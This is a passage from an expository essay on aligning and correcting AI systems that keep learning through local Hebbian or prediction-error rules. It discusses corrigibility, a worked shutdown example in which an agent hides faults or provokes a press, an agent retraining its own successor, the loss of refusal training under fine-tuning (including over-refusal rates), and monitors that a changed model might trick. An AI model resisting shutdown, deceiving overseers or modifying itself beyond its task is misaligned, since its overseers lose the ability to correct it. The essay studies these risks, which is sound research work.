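where $x$ and $y$ are again the activities on either side of the connection. Every connection has its own five numbers $\eta$, $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$. The network starts each run with small random weights and changes them at every time step, using no reward or error signal.

The five numbers come from an *evolution strategy*. Starting from the current set $h$, the computer makes $n$ copies, adds random noise $\sigma\epsilon_i$ to each, runs each one on the task and records its score $F$. It then moves $h$ towards the noise that scored well:

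$$h \leftarrow h + \frac{\alpha}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F(h + \sigma\epsilon_i)\,\epsilon_i.$$

In one task, a network drives a racing car around randomly generated tracks using only screen pixels. The score rewards covering the track quickly. The search had to find five numbers for each of 91,328 plastic connections, or 456,640 in total. The resulting network averaged 872 points over 100 drives, starting each one from new random weights. A network whose fixed weights came from the same evolution strategy averaged 711, and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, had reached 865. When the search could adjust only $A$, which leaves a purely Hebbian product of activities, it failed to solve the task.

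In the second task, a simulated four-legged robot had 1,000 time steps to walk as far as possible in one direction. The search used an undamaged robot and one with a damaged right front leg. Najarro and Risi then tested the results on a robot with a damaged left front leg, which the search had never used.

| Robot | Distance with evolved learning rules | Distance with evolved fixed weights |
|---|---|---|
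| Undamaged | 1,051 | 1,604 |
| Right front leg damaged | 1,019 | 1,431 |
| Left front leg damaged (new) | 452 | 68 |

The plastic network was slower on the familiar bodies but could still walk on the new one, while the fixed network hardly moved. These figures are for the best networks from a single evolutionary run. Results on the new body varied a lot, and some of the evolved rules failed on it completely. Najarro and Risi suspect that reliable adaptation would require searching over many kinds of damage.

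The plastic networks were robust in other ways. They started with random weights and could walk after only 30 to 80 steps. When the experimenters set a group of weights to zero mid-run, the gait recovered within a few steps. Evolving the starting weights along with the rules didn't speed up the search. So nearly all of the specification here was in the rules rather than the starting weights.

The robots' weights change without an objective, but the rules that change them are optimized for one that somebody wrote down, distance walked. The evolution strategy updates these rules using an estimate of the gradient of the average distance. Outer alignment therefore applies again, to the choice of this objective. For the tidying robot, the score could be the number of socks in the basket at the end of a simulated day, which is much closer to the designers' purpose than predicting presses.

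The search still leaves a gap because it tests a rule only in certain bodies and for a set time, and the rule keeps changing the weights afterwards. A score taken over 1,000 steps doesn't measure what the rule does at step 100,000.

Later work has mostly kept this two-level arrangement. In 2025 Leung, Risi and colleagues applied evolved Hebbian rules to more complicated animal-like robots. In *Hebbian Attractor Networks for Robot Locomotion* (2026), Dittrich, van Diggelen and Floreano varied how often the weights change. Their best version averages activity over ten steps, updates the weights every fourth step and rescales them after each update. It scored 7,394 on HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, compared with 3,497 for fixed networks evolved with the same number of adjustable parameters and 9,645 for PPO with a larger network. In a damage test like Najarro and Risi's, the Hebbian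 networks did worse than PPO on the bodies used in training but better on new ones, although the Hebbian search had used six times as many simulation steps.

Dittrich and colleagues also paused the weight changes mid-run. When the weights were updated at every step without averaging, they oscillated in time with the legs, and the robot could no longer move once the changes stopped. The researchers conclude that in such cases evolution "tunes a co-dynamic system rather than creating a metalearning mechanism". In other words, the weight changes are part of how the robot walks, and the network isn't really learning to walk. With slower, averaged updates, the weights settled and the robot kept walking when the changes were paused, which is closer to what Najarro and Risi saw when they froze their walking robot's weights.

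*Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity* (2026) keeps standard local rules such as Oja's and evolves the wiring instead, with a reward gating every weight change. *AutoHebb* (2026) uses an outer loop to adjust the fixed weights, the learning rate and the decay rate according to the network's performance, and the plastic weights then change within each episode. An outer loop needs a score to guide its adjustments, whichever part of the system it adjusts.

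### Local objectives that serve a global one

All the searches above score the whole system and leave its parts without goals. Designers can instead give each part its own objective. Carelessly chosen objectives can make a system cycle, as the two players do in Balduzzi and colleagues' game. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert and Tumer, 1999) presents a way to choose them that provably works, in a specific sense.

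Suppose two tidying robots share a house with three socks on the living room floor and one in the bedroom. Each robot picks a room and clears it. The designers want to maximize $G$, the total number of socks in baskets. If each robot's reward were the number of socks cleared from the room it works in, both would choose the living room and leave the sock in the bedroom.

A *difference reward* gives each robot the total minus what the total would have been without that robot:

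$$D_i = G - G_{-i}.$$

| First robot | Second robot | Total $G$ | $D_1$ | $D_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room | Living room | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Living room | Bedroom | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Bedroom | Living room | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Bedroom | Bedroom | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When both robots are in the living room, either could leave without lowering the total, so each gets a reward of 0. If the second robot moves to the bedroom, its reward and the total both rise by 1.

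The term $G_{-i}$ describes the house without robot $i$, so it doesn't depend on what robot $i$ does. When robot $i$ changes its behaviour and the others don't, $G_{-i}$ stays the same, and $D_i$ changes by the same amount as $G$. A robot can therefore raise its own reward only by raising the total. Wolpert and Tumer call rewards with this property *factored*. *Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents* (Tumer and Agogino, 2002), a paper for NASA, already described such payoffs as "aligned" with the goal of the whole system. According to *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, subtracting any other term that doesn't depend on the robot's own move would also work.

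The same argument applies to the connections of a network. If connection $i$ has weight $w_i$ and its own difference reward, then

$$\frac{\partial D_i}{\partial w_i} = \frac{\partial G}{\partial w_i},$$

since the subtracted term doesn't contain $w_i$. If every weight climbs its own reward, the network as a whole follows the gradient of $G$. A collection of purely local objectives can thus amount to a single global objective, and then the usual definitions of alignment apply in full.

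Rewarding every robot with the total $G$ would also be factored, but difference rewards are usually easier to learn from. In a house with a hundred robots, the total goes up and down with the work of the other ninety-nine, and a robot can hardly detect its own effect. Subtracting $G_{-i}$ from $G$ cancels most of that variation, but it can't always cancel all of it. If the total is the product of two agents' settings, $G = xy$, the first agent should raise $x$ when $y$ is positive and lower it when $y$ is negative, so no reward that depends on $x$ alone could be right in both cases.

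The guarantee holds only when one robot changes its action at a time. If both robots notice that the bedroom is free and move there together, the total falls from 3 to 1. The system can also get stuck. Suppose that moving a sofa is worth 10 and takes two robots. If neither is lifting, a robot that starts alone still gets 0, so neither has a reason to start. Wolpert and Tumer therefore show only that a state in which no agent can gain by changing alone is a *local* maximum of the total.

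Difference rewards also require working out what would have happened without each agent, which is easy in a table of four cases but hard in a real house. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) presents a simulator that can do this for eight agents fighting a spreading fire. It replays each step without one agent's contribution, under the same random events. The score is the average burning time across the map, capped for each cell, so lower is better. Agents scored 26.6% with a shared reward and 20.9% with difference rewards. Difference rewards also beat a simple reward for working next to the fire in all eight paired runs. The replay covers only one step, so the rewards are exact for the burning prevented in that step but not for later effects.

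When the world can't be replayed, a common substitute is to train a network to estimate each agent's contribution. Moghaddasi tested one such method, and its agents did no better than those given the shared reward. Four of the trained networks predicted the team's overall results well, but their estimates of individual actions' contributions were 9 to 42 times too large. The proof holds for the true difference, and predicting the total accurately is no evidence that a network estimates the difference accurately.

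Researchers now use the same idea for teams of language models, where replaying is easier because the text so far can be restored exactly. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) scores an agent by how the joint result changes when that agent is absent. This isn't always worth the effort. A shared reward was sufficient in *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), where several agents each described part of an image and another combined their descriptions. Removing one description gave the combining agent an unfamiliar kind of input, so the difference partly measured how well that agent handled it.

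### Whether local rules form the right concepts

The tidying robot's designers labelled its inputs by hand. A more capable system would have to form its own concept of a sock, or of tidiness, before any signal could attach a drive to that concept. If its concepts were very different from ours, none of the methods above could direct it towards what we mean.

*Hebbian Natural Abstractions*, a series of blog posts by Sam and Jan, argues that local learning may be an advantage here. The posts start from what the alignment researcher John Wentworth calls the *pointers problem*. People value things in the world, such as trees, but "tree" is a concept in their heads, and it is hard to say precisely how the concept corresponds to the world. The authors imagine an AI that takes an instruction to value trees as covering only the trees in one backyard, and then finds that one of the neighbour's trees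 is papier-mâché. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People rarely have this trouble with each other, because their concepts are similar enough for a listener to fill in what a speaker leaves out.
2. They form many of these concepts by observation, without anyone defining them.
3. The similarity must therefore have something to do with how brains learn, and a Hebbian rule is a simple and plausible model of that.
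4. Hebbian learning picks out patterns that are present in the world, so different learners in the same world should find similar ones. Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* makes this claim for a wide range of intelligent agents.
5. An AI that forms its concepts as people do might therefore find it much easier to understand what they mean.

The mathematics behind the fourth step is sound but limited. A single Hebbian unit with some form of decay comes to respond to whatever varies most in its input, as the unit with input variances of 3 and 1 did under Oja's rule. When outside input drives most of the activity in a group of interconnected units, the strength of each connection settles in proportion to how strongly its two units vary together. The network then strengthens signals that several inputs share.

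A Hebbian unit that responds to whatever varies most is still far from learning a concept like "tree". What varies most depends on the sensors. Halving the unit of measurement for the second input doubles its readings and raises their variance from 1 to 4, so the same Hebbian unit in the same room now responds to that input. Two robots with different cameras could therefore form different concepts. What varies most also may not be what people care about. A lamp that is on half the time has a variance of 0.25, while a sock that is in view 5% of the time has a variance of about 0.05, even if people care more about the sock. And a direction of greatest variation isn't a category. Deeper networks with competing units can do better, but purely Hebbian ones are still poor at recognising objects in photographs.

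The third step is weaker. People share genes, bodies, language and upbringing as well as a learning rule, and any of these could explain why their concepts agree. Sam and Jan raise the question of genetics themselves. One reader of the post cited research on folk classification, which apparently found that most cultures without writing have a word for "tree" but not for "plant" or "animal". This gives some support to the idea that "tree" is a natural concept, but it also suggests that agreement may not extend to more abstract concepts, and human values are more abstract still.

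Even if every step held, the resulting system would represent what people mean but not necessarily pursue it. Another reader objected that people care about trees and happy people, and mostly not about the concept of "human values". A good concept gives the designers something to attach a drive to, but attaching it is a separate step. The robot with weights of 1.0 for people and 0.8 for socks could recognise a sock, and the problem was in its weights.

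## Correcting a system that never stops learning

Correcting a learning system means bringing it closer to what its designers want after it has learned something else. The designers may want to change its behaviour, change the learned goal behind that behaviour, or make either change last as the system keeps learning. Achieving one of these doesn't guarantee the others.

After its ten button presses, the tidying robot has a weight of 1.0 for people and 0.8 for socks, and it spends more time with its owners than tidying the floor. A gate across the kitchen door would keep it away from them at dinner, but its goal would stay the same, and it would go to them as soon as someone opened the gate. An engineer could instead remove the goal by setting the person weight to zero. But if someone is nearby at each of the next ten presses, as before, the weight will return to 1.0.

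Freezing a system after training avoids this last problem. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) counts a model as aligned only if it stays within a set tolerance throughout its later learning, not just at the end. But keeping old values isn't always right. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, notes that someone has to decide which values to preserve, which to update and which to apply only in some contexts.

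### Four ways to weaken an attraction

Under the gated rule, it has no effect if the owners stop thanking the robot for its company, because the weights change only at a press. The person weight stays at 1.0 after any number of meetings without a press.

Suppose the designers switch to the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which also learns from presses that don't come. When the robot meets a person, with no sock involved and no press, it predicts a press of size $w$ and gets 0. The change is

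$$\Delta w = 0.1 \times (0 - w) = -0.1\,w.$$

Each unrewarded meeting removes a tenth of the remaining attraction, so the weight falls to $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35, after ten meetings and below 0.1 after 22. The rule works equally fast in the other direction. If the owners relapse after the ten meetings and thank the robot ten times just for being there, the weight climbs back to about 0.77.

The designers could also add a "no" button that sends a signal of −1. Under the gated rule, each press then takes 0.1 from the weight of every feature present, and ten presses bring the person weight to zero. An eleventh makes it negative, and the robot starts to avoid people. A "no" carries no more information about its reasons than a "thank you" does. If a sock has just reached the basket at three of the ten presses, the sock weight falls from 0.8 to 0.5. And because someone has to be nearby to press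 the button, a "no" for a broken vase also counts against people. (Under the robot's original rule, in which each change is proportional to the weight, a negative signal would shrink an attraction but could never turn it into an aversion.)

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a fixed percentage at regular intervals, whatever the robot is doing. At 10% a day, after ten days without presses, the weight for people is 0.35 and the weight for socks is 0.28. The decay weakens the useful drive as fast as the unwanted one, so the robot still prefers people by the same ratio.

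| Correction | Person weight | Sock weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ten meetings without a press, gated rule | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Ten meetings without a press, prediction-error rule | 0.35 | 0.8 |
| Ten "no" presses, three just after a sock | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ten days of 10% decay | 0.35 | 0.28 |

The prediction-error rule spared the socks only because the robot met people when no sock was involved. Another drawback of decay is that it wears away corrections as well as mistakes. If the owners press once a day in the usual proportions, the person weight settles at 1.0, where the daily gain of 0.1 equals the daily loss. If an engineer resets it to zero, it will climb back to about 0.65 in ten days.

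### Responses that come back

The Rescorla–Wagner rule treats extinction (the fading of a response once its reward or punishment stops) as unlearning. *The computational nature of memory modification* calls this the rule's main weakness, because extinguished responses can return. Some of the response may come back after a delay (spontaneous recovery). A rat that has stopped fearing a tone may also fear it again after a few shocks without the tone (reinstatement), or when it returns to the place where it first learned the fear (renewal). The psychologist Mark Bouton proposed that extinction leaves the first memory in place and creates a second one, which competes with it for retrieval.

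This applies to attractions as well as fears. According to *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment*, researchers have found renewal in people, rodents and pigeons, with rewards as well as punishments. Most of these researchers train the subject in one place, extinguish the response in another and then return the subject to the first.

The robot would behave similarly if it had an input for the room it is in. Suppose the living room starts with a weight of 0 and all the unrewarded meetings happen there. The two features share the prediction error, so both weights fall by the same amount until they add up to zero, at 0.5 for people and −0.5 for the living room. The robot now ignores people in the living room, but half of its old attraction to them returns in the kitchen, where the negative weight doesn't apply.

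If the negative weight fades with time, the attraction will return in the living room too. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* explains spontaneous recovery this way. The model predicts that less fear will return after a delay if the test takes place somewhere other than where extinction did, a prediction its authors believed nobody had tested. The robot can also show something like reinstatement. If someone presses the button by phone while the robot is alone in the living room, the error is 1.5 and the room's weight rises from −0.5 to −0.35, so the robot is again slightly drawn to people there.

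Designers who watched the robot only in the living room, right after the correction, would see no sign of any of this.

### Whether a learned value can be erased

One line of research suggested that a memory can be removed, not just suppressed. A 1968 experiment had produced some evidence for this, but few people followed it up until Nader, Schafe and LeDoux published *Fear memories require protein synthesis in the amygdala for reconsolidation after retrieval* (2000). They trained rats to fear a tone by pairing it with a shock. A day later, they played the tone alone in an unfamiliar place to make the rats recall the fear. Immediately afterwards, they infused anisomycin, a drug that stops cells from making proteins, into the amygdala, a brain region involved in storing such memories.

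The next day, these rats showed much less fear of the tone. *Molecular Mechanisms of Reconsolidation-Dependent Memory Updating* stresses that the drug worked only in rats that had just heard the tone again. *The surprising subtleties of changing fear memory* reports that the fear was intact four hours after the treatment but strongly reduced after 24, and that an infusion delayed by six hours had no effect. The usual interpretation is that recalling a memory makes it temporarily unstable, and that the brain has to make new proteins to store it again, a process called *reconsolidation*.

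Researchers disagree about whether blocking reconsolidation erases anything. *Memory retrieval, reconsolidation, and extinction* cites work in which anisomycin after recall prevented both spontaneous recovery and reinstatement, as one would expect if the original memory had changed. But in *Rescue of long-term memory after reconsolidation blockade*, rats that had lost their fear of a place after an infusion into the hippocampus regained it after a single reminder shock. The fear returned even when the experimenters infused anisomycin again after the shock, which should have kept the rats from learning the fear afresh, so some trace of the old fear had apparently survived.

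Other laboratories have had trouble reproducing the effect. Luyten, Schnell and colleagues (2021), in *Lack of drug-induced post-retrieval amnesia for auditory fear memories in rats*, ran seven preregistered experiments with four drugs, including an exact replication of an earlier success. None of the drugs reduced the rats' fear, and the combined data were about ten times as likely if the drugs had no effect as if they had one. Luyten and colleagues injected the drugs into the body rather than the amygdala, so their results don't directly contradict those from 2000. In a control experiment, one of the drugs seemed to strengthen a new fear memory instead of weakening it, although it did disrupt the memory of extinction as expected.

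Cox, Faliagkas and colleagues (2022), in *Interfering With Contextual Fear Memories by Post-reactivation Administration of Propranolol in Mice*, report another series of null results. Stemerding, Stibbe and colleagues (2022), in *Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation*, could not reproduce their laboratory's earlier finding in people, though they caution that their result is hard to interpret. *Behavioural reconsolidation interference not observed in a within-subjects design* cites evidence that journals have favoured positive results. The effect may well be real under some conditions, but nobody can yet specify them well enough to produce it reliably.

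If recall does open a memory to change, the best time to correct a brain-like system would be while the unwanted value is active, for instance while the robot is following someone. Overwriting a stored number is more reliable, and in a robot with two labelled weights it erases the value completely. A large network may spread a value over many connections, so a correction could leave some of it behind. A test made soon afterwards could miss what remains, as shown by the rats whose fear came back after one shock.

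### Corrigibility

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) considers a system that might resist correction, unlike the passive one discussed so far. The paper calls an AI system *corrigible* if the system cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. Such a system tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair broken safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, or at least to report the fault. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds new agents.

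The paper is about agents that maximise expected utility, meaning that they choose whatever action they expect to score best on a utility function $U$, which assigns a number to every outcome. Its argument that such agents resist correction by default runs roughly as follows:

1. The agent chooses actions by how much $U$ it expects them to produce.
2. It understands that its programmers may replace $U$ or turn it off.
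3. If they do, the future will usually contain less $U$, because nothing will be working to increase it.
4. The agent therefore has a reason to prevent the change, by deception if that works best.

Even if the agent knows that its programmers meant to give it a different goal, this doesn't help, because it judges that fact by $U$ as well. Penalties for deception don't solve the problem either, because the agent would still have a reason to search for ways of influencing its programmers that the penalties don't cover. Soares and colleagues compare adding such penalties to fixing a bread-burning toaster by adding a cooling element to compete with the heating coil.

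Shutdown is the simplest case. Suppose that normal operation is worth 10 to an agent, that its programmers are as likely as not to press a shutdown button, and that shutting down after a press is worth $c$. At a cost of 1 to its normal operation, the agent can hide its faults, which cuts the chance of a press to 10%, or misbehave on purpose, which raises it to 90%. The expected values are:

| Value of shutdown, $c$ | Do neither | Hide faults | Provoke a press |
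|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |

The agent hides its faults if shutdown is worth too little to it, and provokes its own shutdown if shutdown is worth too much. In this example, any value between 7.75 and 10.25 keeps the agent honest, because manipulation lowers its utility. If manipulation did not, only a value of exactly 10 would work. Matching the value of shutdown to the value of continuing to run is known as *utility indifference*.

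An indifferent agent still isn't corrigible. *Human Control* (2023) notes that such an agent may have no reason to maintain equipment used only during shutdown, or to avoid building agents that resist correction. The paper also notes that no algorithm at the time met all the criteria from 2015. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a way to alter a goal so that it meets four of the five shutdown conditions Soares and colleagues listed, and an extension addresses the condition about new agents. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the condition that an agent must not cause its own shutdown, because it might be better for an agent to encourage a shutdown request if its actions would lead to catastrophe.

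### Resistance without a utility function

The tidying robot has no utility function, and premise 2 also fails for it because it doesn't represent its own weights, let alone anyone's plan to change them. Soares and colleagues say that simple agents are easy to shut down, and that problems arise when an agent is intelligent enough to think of disabling the shutdown code or manipulating its programmers. The robot is easy to correct because it lacks foresight, and a simple robot trained on a written objective would be just as easy to correct.

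We have some reason to expect systems that keep learning to resist correction less, even when they are more capable. The argument that capable agents will resist correction assumes that they have a fixed standard for judging all possible futures, and local learning doesn't guarantee one. A robot that has learned to seek people in the kitchen and socks in the living room has no single ranking of outcomes to defend. Its preferences also change through ordinary experience, and some learning rules abandon even perfect solutions. A system that does nothing to protect its weights from everyday learning might not protect them from changes made by engineers either.

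But people are plastic and inconsistent too, and most parents would refuse a drug that would make them stop caring about their children. To resist correction, a system needs only a learned goal and enough foresight to see that a correction would interfere with that goal. Byrnes argues that a brain-like AI that plans well would treat its programmers' interventions as obstacles to plan around. Suppose the tidying robot could predict how much company each action would bring. If it learned that it got less company in the days after the engineer with the laptop visited, it might start to avoid the engineer. It would not need a utility function or a concept of a weight to do this. For systems that plan, this argument seems stronger than the opposing one.

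A local rule can also make a robot resist correction without any foresight. Suppose people signal "no" with a remote control that the robot can see. The remote is in view at every "no", so the weight the robot gives it falls by 0.1 each time, from 0 to −0.5 after five. The robot now avoids anyone holding the remote, which makes it harder to correct. Withholding thanks doesn't have this side effect if nothing in the robot's surroundings indicates when thanks are being withheld.

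A system that moves around also influences what it learns. Suppose the robot, under the prediction-error rule, has acquired a weight of −0.5 for visitors. If it stayed with visitors for ten uneventful meetings, the weight would shrink to about −0.17. If it leaves whenever a visitor arrives, the feature is absent and the weight doesn't change. Avoiding visitors therefore prevents the aversion from being corrected, although the robot doesn't intend this. Exposure therapy for phobias deals with the same problem by systematically bringing the patient into contact with what they fear, such as spiders, until the fear diminishes.

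Attractions are easier to correct, because a robot that seeks people will have many unrewarded meetings. But if it can tell people apart, it may spend its time with the one family member who always presses the button, so its attraction to that person never fades.

A more capable system could steer its learning directly. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026) describes controlled experiments in which a coding agent on a routine maintenance task retrained and replaced the model that ran future copies of itself, without being told to train anything. The experiments don't establish that the agent was trying to protect a goal.

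### Language models that change in use

Most language models have fixed weights when people use them. In some newer designs, part of the network keeps changing. *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (2026) describes *fast weights*, a memory that the model updates continually as it reads, which amounts to learning a mapping from keys to values. In the simplest version, the model stores a value $v$ under a key $k$ (both lists of numbers) by changing the memory matrix $W$:

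$$W \leftarrow W + v\,k^{\top}.$$

Each entry in the memory changes by the product of the activity on its two sides, as in Hebb's rule. A common refinement stores only the part of $v$ that the memory does not already predict, which makes it a prediction-error rule like Rescorla and Wagner's.

*The Dragon Hatchling* (2025), from the company Pathway, builds a language model around this idea. The model's working memory consists of connections between artificial neurons, and a Hebbian rule strengthens these connections as the model processes text. Its long-term weights still come from ordinary training on a loss, so it has an objective, but its behavior at any moment also depends on local changes that no engineer has reviewed.

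*Nested Learning* (2025) goes further, with a model that learns its own update rule. Its HOPE architecture combines this self-modifying model with other memory modules, which update at different frequencies to hold information over different lengths of time. *VisionHOPE* (2026), which adapts the self-modifying part to images, explains that this part of the original HOPE couples five memories. Some store content or produce the keys and values, and others control how fast the system learns and how much it retains. In the image version, unrestricted self-modification was unstable, so the designers had to control the step size.

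Such a design complicates each kind of correction. Clearing the fastest memory would remove a habit picked up in the last conversation but not one that had reached a slower module. When experience sets the learning rate, it also determines how easily the system can be corrected. If the tidying robot's rate had dropped from 0.1 to 0.01, ten unrewarded meetings would have left its attraction to people at 0.90 instead of 0.35.

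*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, presented by Jiajun Fan and colleagues in November 2026, describes a language model that can adjust its own ordinary weights. In a commentary with the same title, Downes (2026) explains that the difficulty is finding which of 27 billion parameters to change. The researchers gave the model a broken version of itself to repair, and the repairs worked better in larger models. Such self-repair might help with correction, provided the model and its designers agree about what is broken.

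### Whether safety training lasts

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and researchers have measured how further training affects those refusals. These models learn by gradient descent on explicit losses, so the results are only indirect evidence about local learning rules. But they do show whether a correction survives later, unrelated training.

In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained two models on three harmless tasks in turn: writing code, summarising German text and answering science questions. They tried all six orders and tested each model on 240 harmful requests. On average, Mistral-7B went from complying with 52.1% of the requests to 68.7%, and Llama-3-8B from 5.8% to 33.5%.

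Llama's final figure ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% depending on the order of the tasks. Science questions raised the figure only to 10.4% when they came first, but the final figure averaged 47.7% when they came last. Someone who tested each task separately would not have predicted this, and a system that learns from whatever happens to it has no fixed order of tasks to test.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado then mixed 500 safety examples into the 5,000 examples for each task. They compared two ways of using them, over three of the six orders. In one, the model learned to reproduce good answers, including refusals. In the other, it learned to match the output probabilities of the original model. For Mistral, the results were:

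| Training | Complied with harmful requests | Refused harmless but alarming-looking requests |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.1% | 13.0% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% |
| Tasks and good answers | 1.0% | 66.4% |
| Tasks and original model's outputs | 46.7% | 18.1% |

Matching the original model mostly preserves its behavior, including its faults. Training on good answers corrects those faults but overcorrects, and Mistral refuses two thirds of a test's harmless requests, which are designed to look alarming. Scores on the three tasks were similar under all the methods, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed both problems.

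The same question arises when a model's weights change during use. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (2026) found that safety training was fragile under such changes in several models with public weights.

### Monitoring a moving target

Designers could instead try to look inside a system and catch an unwanted goal as it forms. Byrnes gave four reasons in 2026 not to rely on this for brain-like AI. People may never understand some of what the system has learned, such as the thousands of hard-to-describe habits of a charismatic salesperson. If each item takes careful study, nobody will get through millions of them. The system keeps learning, so its developers would have to keep pausing it to repeat the analysis. And a less careful competitor who didn't pause would overtake them.

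Byrnes isn't against interpretability as one part of a plan, and his objections have partial answers. One reader pointed out that, on Byrnes's own account, the brain's innate circuits rely on the predictions of Thought Assessors rather than deciphering the cortex's thoughts. Engineers could likewise train parts of an AI to predict outcomes that people understand. Byrnes revised his text in response. These predictors would still have to stay accurate as the rest of the system changed.

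Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They trained probes on the internal activity of eight chat models to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, then froze the probes and applied them to 138 versions of those models further trained on harmless data. In 84 of these versions, compliance with harmful requests had risen by at least 10 percentage points.

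The probes worked as well as before when they read the activity at the end of the user's request. The separation between harmful and harmless requests was 97% to 113% of its original size in every version, even one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. But at the last position before the model begins its answer, the versions with weakened refusals kept a median of only 38% of the original separation, and the probes, with their original threshold, missed a median of 39% of harmful requests.

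As in extinction, the response had changed while something learned earlier remained in place. This answers part of Byrnes's third objection, because a monitor can keep working after the weights change without anyone repeating the analysis. But the monitor's designers have to know where to read. The further training was also short, usually 200 steps, and detecting whether a request is harmful is much simpler than detecting what a system is trying to achieve. Cao and colleagues add that their probes show what information a model carries but not whether the model uses it.

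Other internal measures are less dependable. Earlier research had linked refusal to a single direction in a model's internal activity, but Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that preserving this direction did not ensure safety. Mistral models trained to match the original model's outputs had a refusal direction with a cosine similarity of 0.976 to the original's, but they complied with 46.7% of harmful requests. Those trained on good answers had a similarity of only 0.718 and complied with 1.0%.

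Byrnes also considers keeping a copy of the system from before it changed and letting that copy veto some of the later version's decisions. He thinks this is reasonable but insufficient, since the later version might learn to trick the copy, or might have changed for the better, in which case the copy could hold it back.

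## Competing definitions of alignment for these systems

To correct or monitor a system, designers need to know what counts as correct behavior. The usual pair of definitions measures this against a training objective, but these systems have no global one. An as-if objective, which the learning rule can be described as optimizing, can't replace it, because a rule may have many of these and a developer could pick the most flattering. Some alignment researchers keep the pair but change what it compares, and others abandon it. One writer denies that a system without a reward function has the alignment problem.

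Two systems can serve as test cases. One is the tidying robot at the end of its first day, with weights of 0.67 for people and 0.46 for socks. The other is Der and Martius's crawling humanoid. It has no reward and no task, so suppose someone now wants it to cross a room without bumping into anyone.

### Moving the pair inside the system

Byrnes keeps both terms and applies them to the two parts into which he divides the brain. In a brain-like AI, programmers would write the innate part as ordinary code, including a reward function. The learned part would include a *value function*, which takes a plan the system is considering and predicts how much reward it would bring. Byrnes's *The technical alignment problem* (revised January 2026) gives these definitions:

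- *Outer alignment* is agreement between the designers' intentions and the innate code. The code should give higher rewards when the system does what the designers intended, and lower rewards when it doesn't.
- *Inner alignment* is agreement between the innate code and the value function. The value of a plan should match the reward that carrying it out would actually bring.

A system with both kinds of alignment tries to do what its designers meant it to try to do.

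Byrnes warns that his use of "inner alignment" differs from the original, though he thinks the two have a lot in common. In the original scheme, evolution can be the training process, and using contraception is then a failure of inner alignment because evolution selected for reproduction. In Byrnes's scheme, the genome corresponds to the programmers' code, and inner alignment fails when a person's plans don't reflect how rewarding the results would be.

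This version has the advantage of following a real boundary in the system, between the code that people wrote and can read and whatever the system learned. If the system misbehaves, its designers can check whether the reward was wrong or the value function predicted it badly. The definitions also don't require a search through many candidate systems, so they suit a single system that learns over its lifetime.

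These systems require a reward signal, and Byrnes is pessimistic about the simplest kind, a button that designers press whenever the AI does what they meant. He says this might produce an AI that tortures people unless they press the button.

Byrnes's own view of which rewards are safe raises a more awkward objection. He calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on visible behaviour and the state of the world. He believes behaviorist rewards always produce badly misaligned AI of this type, and that the only hope is rewards that also depend on what the system is thinking. But he says the split between inner and outer alignment sometimes breaks down for these non-behaviorist rewards. Suppose a learned monitor reads the system's plans and lowers the reward when it detects deception. If it misses a deceptive plan, the failure looks like an outer one because the reward is wrong, but also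 like an inner one because the fault is in something learned. Byrnes replies that the rest of his analysis still holds, and that the two problems probably don't have separate solutions anyway.

For the tidying robot, a button press can stand in for the reward. Outer alignment is then imperfect, because only 16 of the 20 presses followed a sock. Inner alignment doesn't apply, because the robot's weights aren't predictions.

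Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, the weights predict presses. After the original ten presses, the robot had a weight of 1 for people and 0 for socks. Its predictions were correct for every situation it had met, so it was inner-aligned as far as anyone could tell from its training, even though it would not seek out socks. Byrnes lists this kind of ambiguity about what earned the reward among the main obstacles to inner alignment.

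Neither definition applies to the humanoid. Its designers wrote code that affects how it moves, but that code doesn't rank outcomes, and the humanoid has no value function.

### Dropping the pair

The alignment researcher Alex Turner thinks the pair is misleading even for systems that have a reward function. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues roughly as follows:

1. When a reward arrives, the training algorithm makes the decisions that led to it more likely in similar situations.
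2. Those decisions depended on what the system was representing at the time. A robot that is putting trash in a can is probably representing the trash and the can, not the reward.
3. Training therefore strengthens tendencies to notice trash and put it away, and doesn't automatically create a desire for reward.
4. Training does select for systems that get a lot of reward. But it selects just as strongly for anything that always goes with reward in training, such as reaching the goal, or reaching red things if the goal is the only red object.
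5. A system that already wants to put trash away has a reason not to start wanting reward instead, because it would then put away less trash.
6. Reward is therefore unlikely to become a trained system's main goal, and designers shouldn't treat the reward function as a statement of the goal they want.

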